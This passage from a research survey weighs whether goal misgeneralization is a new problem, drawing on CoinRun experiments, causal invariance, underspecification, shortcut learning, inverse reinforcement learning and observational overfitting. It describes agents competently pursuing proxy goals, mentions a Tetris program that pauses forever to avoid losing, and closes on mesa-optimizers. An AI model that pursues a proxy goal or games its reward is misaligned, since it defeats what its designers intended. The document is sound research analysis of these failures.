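Suppose the designers had two generators, one that puts the coin in a random spot in 2% of levels and another that does so in 20%. Ignoring the few random coins that land at the end or in the agent's path, running to the end would earn the reward in 98% of the first generator's levels and 80% of the second's, while going to the coin would earn it in all of them. Both methods could now favor the coin, but so could ordinary training, because only going to the coin succeeds in every level. Arjovsky and colleagues recognize in their paper's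 closing dialogue that when some model makes no errors in any environment, empirical risk minimization can find it, although it may need data from many environments. An invariance penalty might still make better use of a few unusual levels. But the causal methods need some levels with randomly placed coins, and training on such levels considerably reduced the failure in Langosco and colleagues' experiments without any such penalty.

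The causal account also needs the reward to have a definite value when someone changes one feature and leaves the other alone. Without that value, the account can't determine whether color or shape causes the reward in the maze experiment with the yellow gem and the red line, where the agent went to the gem 89% of the time.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Researchers had applied the causal account to agents before goal misgeneralization had a name. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied agents that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. In their example, a network learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is on in nearly every recorded image of braking, so a network that brakes when the light is on will rarely differ from the driver. On the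 road, however, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by showing agents their own previous action in five control tasks and video games. These agents either needed many more demonstrations than agents without that information or failed outright. In Pong, the agent that saw its previous action predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings better but scored lower when it played. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in other researchers' earlier driving experiments. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better, but on average it drove about half as far and collided nearly twice as often. In both cases, the agent that performed worse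 at the task did better on held-out data from the training distribution.

Their remedy was to test different guesses about the causes. With n input variables there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, and they trained one network that can act on any of them. They then either ran the network with different sets and favored those that earned more reward, or asked the expert what to do in situations where the sets led to different actions. In the two simplest tasks, tens of episodes were enough to find the true causes. The procedure requires gathering new data in which the misleading correlation fails. In CoinRun, that would mean letting the agent play levels where the coin has moved. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues used simplified environments to which they had added the misleading cue themselves.

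A car that fails to brake has lost a skill, but it isn't clear that it is competently pursuing a different goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction. It notes that earlier work treated causal confusion as a reason agents completely fail to learn goal-directed behavior, but that the same confusion can also make an agent optimize the wrong goal, as in CoinRun. This supports the critic's view of what causes the failure, although the earlier experiments were mostly about lost competence.

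### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked whether an agent needs causal knowledge to cope with new situations, or whether other inductive biases could be enough. They proved that any agent that performs well under a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data.

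Their theorem describes the world as a network of variables, with arrows from direct causes to effects. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a single decision, which is scored by a known utility function. A shift changes the value of one or more variables by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the others, such as moving an object three steps to the left, or picks among several such changes at random. The agent learns which shift has occurred and must make the best decision under each. The decision must not affect the parts of the environment on which the utility depends, and the best decision must depend on how the environment's variables are distributed. Then, for all but a few finely tuned environments, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct every arrow and probability upstream of the utility. If the agent falls short of the best possible utility by at most δ, the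 reconstruction is approximate. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be lost.

The reconstruction works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Ceriscioli and Mohan work through an example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* whose numbers also fit a choice about an umbrella. The agent scores 1 if it takes the umbrella on a rainy day or leaves it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter makes the sky clear with probability q and otherwise makes it rain. If a clear sky still brings rain 30% of the time, leaving the umbrella has an expected score of 0.7q, and taking it has 0.3q + (1 − q). The best decision changes at q = 5/7, where the two scores are equal.

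An observer who sees the switch at 5/7 can calculate that the chance of a dry day under a clear sky is 1/(2 × 5/7), or 0.7. The experimenter then repeats the test with a cloudy sky and forced dry weather instead of a clear sky and forced rain. If the switch comes at 5/9, the chance of rain under clouds is 0.9. The chance of rain differs between the two skies, so the observer draws an arrow from sky to rain without having measured either.

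The theorem also applies to domain adaptation. Treating a flu epidemic as label shift relies on knowing that flu causes fever. If fever caused flu, the chance of flu given fever would be the stable quantity, and a diagnostic program would have to adjust differently. Records from one season can't in general show which causes which. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to covariate and label shift involves a hidden causal discovery problem, though unlabelled data from the new domain can sometimes help solve it.

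CoinRun violates one of the original conditions because the agent's moves affect which states it reaches. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed that condition in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* and applied the result to sequential tasks in which the agent sees only part of the environment. The algorithm in their workshop paper still requires a known utility function, a full list of variables and the agent's best policy under every mixture of shifts, which is more robustness than any real agent has shown.

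*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, raises two further objections. The first is that real agents have to detect a change through their own senses, while the theorem assumes they are told about it. Richens and Everitt answer that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge required for the easier task is also required for the harder one. The second objection is that the theorem concerns only behavior. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, but this doesn't show that the network contains such a model as a separate part or uses it to choose actions.

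The more important limitation for the dispute over goals is that the theorem takes the utility function as given. If the utility is getting the coin, the theorem applies only to an agent that reliably gets it wherever it is, which excludes the agent that runs past the coin. If the utility were reaching the end of the level, that same agent might well count as robust, since moving the coin doesn't stop it. The theorem would then imply that it knows what causes success at the wrong task. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility function defined on its variables, so knowing how the world works does not determine which goal an agent pursues.

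*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how better causal prediction could increase goal misgeneralization in an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the effects of its actions and another that estimates reward. If the reward model is systematically biased, a better model of the effects can make the agent plan more competently toward the wrong goal. A critic can answer that the reward model is also a predictor, so invariant causal prediction could in principle find the direct causes of reward. This would again require training environments in which those causes vary separately from the proxies.

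## The view that goal misgeneralization is underspecification

When training never separates the intended goal from a proxy, as in CoinRun, something other than the reward must determine which one the agent learns. By 2020, machine learning researchers were calling this condition underspecification. Their work is probably the strongest support for the claim that goal misgeneralization is an old idea, because it goes beyond the general point that distribution shift might cause trouble and explains how an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

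### Many models with the same error

The idea goes back at least to the statistician Leo Breiman. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) considered the problem of finding the best linear equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations may have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman printed three such equations that have almost no variables in common, so they differ on which variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He called this pattern the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one incident.

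Breiman was mainly concerned about interpretation. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains that, because of the Rashomon effect, a modeler can't determine which model generated the data. The effect matters less for prediction, as long as new data are of the same kind, because all the models predict about equally well.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, asked what happens to models when the data change. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar average loss on the training distribution. A pipeline that selects predictors only by that loss has no basis for choosing among them, so it may return one that performs badly on different data even when a good one was available.

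Their simplest example is an epidemic model in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. Growth of 0.2 a day fits both β = 1.2 with D = 1 and β = 0.25 with D = 20. The largest share of the population infected at once is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, which is 1.5% for the first pair of values and 48% for the second.

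D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best predictor on the training data has to use a misleading feature. They describe underspecification as a lack of positivity, the same missing overlap that defeats importance weighting. Colored MNIST is a structural case, since color predicts the training labels better than shape does. CoinRun isn't, because going to the coin earns just as much in training as running to the end. Their account therefore fits CoinRun better than much of the work on causal invariance does.

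### Comparing copies that differ only in their random seed

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model with different random seeds, which set arbitrary choices such as the network's starting weights. They check that the copies do equally well on held-out data, then give every copy the same stress tests for behavior that held-out data don't cover. A defect that the training data make unavoidable should appear in every copy, so if the copies differ, the training pipeline did not determine that behavior.

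For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They then stress-tested the copies on corrupted ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test images | Mean accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
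| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varies more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. Two copies give different answers for 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Still, average accuracy on pixelated images drops by far more than the copies differ from each other. Every copy does badly on these images, and variation between seeds can't explain the part of the failure they share. D'Amour and colleagues reply that changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of equally good predictors, so their method underestimates the problem.

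The language experiments by D'Amour and colleagues are closer to a choice between two rules. They trained the language model BERT five times and adapted each version 20 times to the task of deciding which of two people a pronoun refers to. All 100 predictors scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They also measured how closely each predictor's associations between gender and profession followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy on the task. A predictor could therefore do the task well without relying strongly on stereotypes, and the random seed influenced how much it relied on them.

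Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same method to agents. They simplified Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line maze and tested the yellow gem against lines of several colors, not only red. Each experiment used 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which set both the starting weights and the training mazes. When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the gem. When it was green, many preferred the line, but others still preferred the gem. Most agents remained competent in both tests. A trained agent typically reached an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

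The explanation seems to be how the agents receive color. The network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can learn to detect the yellow line through either channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that agents relying on the red channel choose the gem over a green line, while those relying on the green channel choose the line. The apparent preference for color over shape would then be partly an arbitrary choice between channels.

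This is the most direct experimental support for the critic's view, because changing the seed alone can change which object a competent agent pursues. But comparing seeds can miss underspecification, as it would have in the red line experiment. Langosco and colleagues' training data left open whether an agent should pursue the line or the gem, yet the learning algorithm nearly always produced agents that went to the gem, whatever the seed.

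Rare outcomes are another difficulty. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Developers who train a large model once don't have hundreds of copies to compare it with, so they can't check this way whether it is an outlier. Choosing the copy that does best on a stress test may not help either, because its score may not carry over to another test set. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared models trained with different random seeds by how often one can prove that small changes to an input leave the model's answer unchanged. Scores on two test sets had a correlation of at least 0.966 for handwritten digits, but the correlation fell as low as 0.311 for a dataset called Mars Frost.

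### Shortcut learning

The seed experiments show that training can leave open which rule a network learns, and research on shortcut learning describes which rules networks tend to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on held-out data from the same distribution but fails on data from a different one. The paper describes a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all identified the object correctly. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved.

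Geirhos and colleagues note that the network could not have inferred from its training data that shape was the intended feature. They also point out that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it detects the same patterns all over an image. This inductive bias would not have ruled out counting pixels.

Geirhos and colleagues come very close to the later definition of goal misgeneralization. Image networks confidently label some abstract patterns as guitars, so they do generalize to unfamiliar images. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the problem is "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". They list covariate shift and dataset bias among the older names under which researchers had studied this problem, and don't present it as a discovery.

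Geirhos and colleagues' short discussion of reinforcement learning is less helpful to the critic. They mainly use a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing to show how hard it is to design a reward without loopholes. They also mention robots that adapt too closely to a simulator and then struggle in the real world. The general idea of shortcut learning covers CoinRun, but they didn't describe a case like it, in which the reward is correct and a competent agent pursues something else.

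### What Shah and colleagues add

Shah and colleagues' formal model in *Goal Misgeneralization* begins with almost the same idea as D'Amour and colleagues' definition of underspecification. Misgeneralization can occur when two settings of a network's parameters both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Inductive biases and chance, including the random starting weights, determine which setting training produces. Shah and colleagues call this the standard framework, cite D'Amour and colleagues, and explain that goal misgeneralization arises because the feedback is underspecified, so they already largely accept this part of the critic's argument.

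When training produces the wrong setting, they count it as goal misgeneralization only if the model still has the abilities that the intended task needs and its behavior amounts to doing some other task well. The 50 image networks are right about only 9% of images with altered contrast, but there is no sign that they are doing another task well, so this is underspecification without goal misgeneralization.

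The two ideas also differ in that underspecification is a property of a training pipeline, whereas goal misgeneralization is something a trained model does in a particular situation. CoinRun's training levels would still be underspecified even if one run happened to produce an agent that went to the coin. The critic can therefore say that underspecification makes goal misgeneralization possible, but not that the two terms mean the same thing.

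The word "underspecification" can cause confusion because it is used in different senses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) associates "under-specification" with goal misspecification, in which designers don't fully state what they want, and attributes goal misgeneralization to limited training data. In D'Amour and colleagues' usage, a pipeline can be underspecified even if its designers stated the task perfectly.

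### Image classifiers with wrong goals

Shah and colleagues gave the critics further material in an appendix, where they reinterpret four known errors of image classifiers as goal misgeneralization:

| Intended goal | Misgeneralized goal |
|---|---|
| Detect tumors | Detect rulers |
| Detect pneumonia | Detect the hospital |
| Detect wolves | Detect snow |
| Detect criminals | Detect smiles |

The tumor program was more likely to call a skin growth malignant if the photograph included a ruler. The pneumonia program gave higher probabilities of pneumonia to X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. The work on wolves dates from 2016, and Geirhos and colleagues had already used the pneumonia program as an example of a shortcut. If these are cases of goal misgeneralization, researchers had documented the phenomenon before it had that name.

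The table gives weaker support to the critics' narrower claim about underspecification, because its cases have different causes. The researchers who trained the wolf classifier deliberately used only wolf pictures with snow in them. Snow and the animal's appearance could both identify a wolf in training, so this case resembles CoinRun. The pneumonia case is closer to a structural failure. When an X-ray is ambiguous, knowing how common pneumonia is at the hospital improves the prediction, so a program that ignored the hospital would probably have scored worse in training.

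D'Amour and colleagues classify a case much like the ruler case as structural too. Doctors had drawn ink marks around growths they judged cancerous, and they may have based that judgment on information that wasn't in the photograph. The most accurate predictor on such data has to use the ink. This is a known kind of spurious correlation, but it doesn't involve two equally good rules.

The table also applies Shah and colleagues' own definition too loosely. It lists the same capability, "image feature detection", for all four classifiers. A classifier needs that ability to find a ruler, but having it doesn't show that the classifier could detect tumors after a little extra training, which is roughly what the definition requires. If competence is judged this loosely, almost any classifier that uses a shortcut has a misgeneralized goal. Someone defending goal misgeneralization as a separate concept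 would do better to leave some of these cases out.

### The flight-booking assistant

Another appendix gives an example without neural networks. An assistant books flights for a user, Alice, after observing which flights she chooses. It assumes she scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it searches for weights that would explain her choices. Her true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes all three. The assistant happens to find (1, −5, 2), which would mean she likes expensive flights and night flights.

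Both sets of weights explain everything the assistant has seen. Flights 1 and 4 are the ones Alice chose:

| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen over 2 and 3 | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| 4, chosen over 5 and 6 | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |

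Alice took the only non-stop flight both times. A strong enough dislike of stops accounts for that, whatever she thinks of the price or the hour. With the weights θ for cost, stops and night, her choices imply only that

3θ_cost ≥ θ_stops, θ_night ≥ θ_cost + θ_stops, θ_cost + θ_night ≥ θ_stops

If θ_stops is −5, the weights on cost and night can each be positive or negative.

Suppose Alice's next options are a non-stop day flight that costs 4 and a non-stop night flight that costs 9. By her true weights they score −4 and −12, but by the learned weights they score 4 and 11, so the assistant books the flight she would like less. It calculates the scores correctly but pursues the wrong goal. One earlier choice between two non-stop day flights at different prices would have ruled out the learned weights. In this example, underspecification explains the whole failure, and the words "goal" and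 "capability" only describe its result.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

The assistant is doing a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward from its behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the central difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behavior optimal. Their basic theorem describes that set. Let R list the reward for arriving at each state, and let P_π and P_a be tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy π and under some other action a. If γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, then π is optimal exactly when

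(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

where I is the identity matrix. The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent can expect from each state if it follows π. The inequality therefore requires that switching to action a for one step never leads to a better position on average. Alice's three inequalities are the same kind of condition for a single decision. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the theorem, since every policy is then equally good.

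Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated the harmless part of this ambiguity from the rest. Doubling all of Alice's weights would not change any of her choices, so an observer loses nothing by failing to detect it. They call this representational unidentifiability and include the all-zero reward in it. Experimental unidentifiability means that two rewards explain the behavior seen so far but would lead to different behavior elsewhere, as Alice's true and learned weights do. Langosco and colleagues use this distinction when discussing related work and note that goal misgeneralization tends to arise when several rewards are indistinguishable in training.

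Amin and Singh also proved that experiments can remove the second kind of ambiguity. Their example is an agent that always walks to a square x in a grid. It might value only x, or it might also value another square, y, slightly less. An observer can add walls that make x harder to reach and see whether the agent goes to y instead. If the observer can create any transitions between d states, the number of experiments needed to estimate the reward to within ε, apart from the harmless ambiguity, grows only as log(d/ε). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch later showed that, for agents whose objective also favors some randomness in their actions, observing behavior under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can be enough.

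Langosco and colleagues did something similar when they moved the coin to find out what their agent was pursuing. But the theorems assume that one fixed reward explains the agent's behavior everywhere and that the agent acts optimally for it, and neither is guaranteed for a trained network. Shah and colleagues define a model's goals relative to a setting, so the same model can have different goals in training and in the test. An observer who has identified the goal in one set of levels may therefore have to identify it again in the next.

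## Earlier work on generalization in deep reinforcement learning

If anyone discovered goal misgeneralization before safety researchers named it, they were most likely working in deep reinforcement learning, the field that trains neural networks as agents. From about 2018, researchers there increasingly tested agents on levels the agents had never played, and Langosco and colleagues later adapted most of their experiments from this work. The earlier researchers knew that agents fail in new situations. It is less clear whether they knew that an agent could keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, and the answer depends largely on what they measured.

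### Levels as contexts

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such experiments with a single formal model, the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a distribution over starting states, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. In the contextual version every state is a pair (c, s′). The context c fixes whatever is particular to a level and stays the same for the whole episode, while s′ changes as the agent acts. The probability of a starting state then has two factors:

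p(c, s′) = p(c) p(s′ | c)

The context can affect the starting position, the physics, the image the agent receives and the reward. Let R(π, C) be the total reward that a policy π can expect per episode, averaged over a set of contexts C. Researchers train the policy on one set, test it on another without further practice, and calculate the generalization gap:

Gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

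In the original CoinRun, the context is a level's seed. The set of contexts for Langosco and colleagues' experiment must also include levels with the coin in other places. C_train then contains only levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and C_test contains levels with the coin placed at random.

The model can therefore describe the experiment, but the gap between training and test reward doesn't show how the agent failed. Suppose one agent runs to the end of every test level and touches the coin by chance in 20% of them. Another heads for the coin, reaches it in 20% of the levels and dies on an obstacle in the rest. If both collected every coin in training, at 10 points each, both have a gap of 10 − 2 = 8. Kirk and colleagues point out a different weakness of the gap. It is about zero for an agent that acts at random, because such an agent does equally badly everywhere. They recommend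 using test reward as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, but the two agents in the coin example also have the same test reward.

The survey's discussion of how to choose training and test levels is the part closest to CoinRun. In one example, an agent trains on levels where either friction or gravity varies while the other stays normal. Testing it with both lowered combines familiar values in a new way, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. They also warn that if two factors are too closely linked in the training levels, the agent can't learn that they vary independently, which makes every kind of generalization harder.

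CoinRun's training levels link the coin's position to that of the final wall in this way. A coin halfway along a long level may be at a distance where the agent has often found coins in shorter levels. The agent has also seen walls as far away as the one in the long level, but never in the same level as a coin at that distance. A critic could fairly cite this to explain why the altered game is difficult. This explanation predicts that the agent will do worse, but not whether it will run to the wall, stop halfway or fall into a pit.

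### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe and colleagues used CoinRun to find out how many levels an agent has to train on before it can play new ones. They trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on a practically unlimited supply, of which each agent encountered about two million. They repeated the experiment five times with two kinds of network, a small one with three convolutional layers and a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent got the coin.

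| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks have a gap of about 33 percentage points. For IMPALA, the gap shrinks to 0.3 points at 16,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap at 500 levels with standard techniques from supervised learning, such as masking random patches of the image. These helped, but making the agent's actions more random helped more.

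The failures in this table are almost certainly failures of capability. An episode ends when the agent gets the coin, dies or uses up 1,000 steps. Since the coin is always at the far end, an agent that gets there collects it whether or not it was pursuing the coin. The agents trained on 100 levels failed on a third of new levels, where they must have died or run out of time. For the same reason, the best agents' 98% score is no evidence that they had learned to pursue the coin.

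The same paper includes CoinRun-Platforms, a game in which running to the right would not have been enough. Several coins are scattered over platforms, and the agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps. Agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and only 2.2 on new ones, while agents trained on unlimited levels scored about 16 on both. But Cobbe and colleagues trained separate agents for this game and tested them on more levels of the same game. They didn't report how an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun performed in CoinRun-Platforms. Such a result might have been hard to interpret anyway, because the levels are larger and the game requires memory.

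Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and moved on only after completing each one. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general. Because the agents' skill did not carry over, they could not have competently pursued a wrong goal.

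Other researchers adopted the same design. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and tested them on an unlimited supply of levels, with the coin still at the end. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a report on a Procgen competition, contrasts robustness to domain shift with "true generalization across a task distribution". Under that definition, a test with the coin moved would not have counted as a test of true generalization.

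The software also made such a test less likely. Kirk and colleagues criticize benchmarks like Procgen because researchers can choose only a seed and cannot directly control individual features of a level. No seed in the original CoinRun puts the coin halfway through a level, so a researcher had to suspect that the coin's position mattered and then rewrite the level generator to test it.

### Observational overfitting

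*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) is the best candidate for an earlier account of what causes goal misgeneralization. It studies agents that mistakenly associate reward with irrelevant features of their observations. Its opening example is an agent trained on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the agent is rewarded for moving forward through the level. Maps of which parts of the image affected the agent's choices highlighted the timer and scoreboard. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points, presumably by memorizing what to do at each moment.

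Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the effect seems real but modest. The agent had used a feature that tracked progress in training but was unreliable elsewhere, which is close to what happened in Langosco and colleagues' experiment. However, the Sonic agent used the timer to decide when to act, and the study gives no evidence that it was trying to do anything other than move forward, as the designers wanted.

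Song and colleagues also give a mathematical version. They keep the underlying game fixed and change only how the agent sees it. Part of each observation depends on the game's state s in the same way in every level, and the rest depends on it in a way peculiar to that level. In the simplest case, the agent receives two lists of numbers, W_c s and W_θ s, where the matrix W_c is the same everywhere and W_θ is random for each level θ. Both preserve all the information in s, so multiplying either list by the transpose of its matrix recovers s. If the best action is P s for some matrix P, an agent trained on a single level can compute it from any mixture of the two lists:

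α P W_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α) P W_θᵀ(W_θ s) = P s

Every value of α gives the same actions and therefore the same training reward. In a new level with a different matrix W_θ′, the action becomes

α P s + (1 − α) P W_θᵀW_θ′ s

Now only α = 1 is reliably correct, because W_θᵀW_θ′ no longer recovers the state. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random starting point can't remove the second term, so some generalization gap is inevitable. In multi-step versions, they find that adding layers reduces the gap, even though the extra layers don't let the agent represent any new policies.

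This is underspecification in an agent, worked out a year before D'Amour and colleagues published their general account, and it strengthens the critic's case considerably. But the resulting failure differs from goal misgeneralization. An agent with α = 0.5 gets half of its control signal from a calculation that no longer works, so it steers badly rather than steering well toward something else. Song and colleagues, like most of the field, measured the damage as a difference in reward. When they trained 16 network designs on 100 CoinRun levels, all scored 9 or 10 out of 10 in training and between 2.5 and 6.5 on new levels, which also had the coin at the end.

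Their definition doesn't quite cover the altered CoinRun either, since moving the coin changes the state of the game and not just its appearance. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a looser wording that fits better. It describes the problem as overfitting to a misleading signal that is correlated with progress but doesn't generalize to new levels, and adds that many policies may fit the observed data while few capture how the environment really works. Both statements are true of the agent that runs past the coin, but they apply equally to one that mistimes its jumps.

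### Changes in physics and appearance

Researchers in continuous control, where an agent's actions are quantities such as the force applied at a robot's joint, did test agents outside the training distribution. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) complained that their field usually trained agents in largely deterministic simulators and judged algorithms by training performance alone. They noted that testing generalization under domain shift was not standard practice, although real-world use would require it. Kirk and colleagues list the paper's benchmark as one that varies the physics and the observations.

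Changes of this kind usually leave the desired behavior the same, but the agent may no longer be able to produce it. A simulated robot that has learned to walk on one surface may fall on a more slippery one. The desired behavior also usually stays the same when engineers train a robot in simulation and then use it in reality. Kirk and colleagues expect the physics and the images to change in this case, but probably not the reward. Engineers often randomize the simulator during training to help the robot keep its skill when conditions change.

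The survey catalogs 55 environments for testing generalization. Of these, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the physics, with many varying more than one. The 20 that vary the reward are less relevant to misgeneralized goals than they may seem. In those environments, researchers often have to tell the agent which goal applies, because otherwise no single policy could succeed in every context. They are testing whether an agent can carry out a new instruction. The CoinRun agent received no instruction, and a single policy, going to the coin, is best in every level.

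### Whether anyone had separated goals from skills

None of the pre-2021 benchmark studies described here reports an agent that stays competent while pursuing the wrong target, and none separates that failure from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues write that earlier work had typically studied capability failures and that no academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization. They had an interest in saying so, and a less prominent paper may well contain an example. But the leading benchmarks support their claim, since the original CoinRun could not have revealed the difference between the two kinds of failure.

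Before 2021, some safety researchers had proposed experiments in which an agent would keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, a failure the benchmark studies had not described. Langosco and colleagues credit their keys and chests experiment to an idea Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. They credit another, in which an agent learns to find cheese that is always in the same corner of a maze, to an idea Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020.

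Kirk and colleagues do make one similar distinction, for agents trained on a reward function inferred from human demonstrations. Both the inferred reward and the agent's policy have to remain right in new contexts, and the survey treats these as separate problems. This is nearly the division between goals and capabilities, but it depends on an explicit reward model that researchers can check on its own. In CoinRun the reward was correct in every context, and whatever goal the agent had was part of its policy.

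An earlier version of Langosco and colleagues' paper called goal misgeneralization an "objective robustness failure". The final version of the survey, from January 2023, uses neither term and doesn't cite the paper. It does criticize reporting generalization as a single number, and recommends separate scores for several kinds of test level. Separate scores would show a sharp drop in performance when the coin moves, but not the reason for it.

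More recent work has studied both capability and goals. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and then moved them to more difficult ones. It examined a question about capability, whether the agent's internal model of the game could represent newly appearing enemies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) and Brown and Young's maze experiments (2026) examine goals separately from capability, and both use the safety researchers' term "goal misgeneralization".

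## The view that wrongly learned goals are a distinct problem

While reinforcement learning benchmarks were still measuring failure by lost reward, a few safety researchers began to describe an agent's goal and its skills as able to fail separately. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a wrongly learned goal a robustness problem, and the two papers that established the name "goal misgeneralization" in 2022 both describe it as one kind of generalization failure. These researchers kept the problem within the subject of distribution shift, but argued for a separate category because such failures can have worse consequences than others and may need different remedies.

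### Two ways to fail in a new situation

Training adjusts a network according to how well it performs, with little regard to how it works inside. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned that the network could, in principle, become an optimizer, which they define as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score highly on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. A training algorithm is one because it searches for good network weights. If the network it produces also runs a search of its own, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

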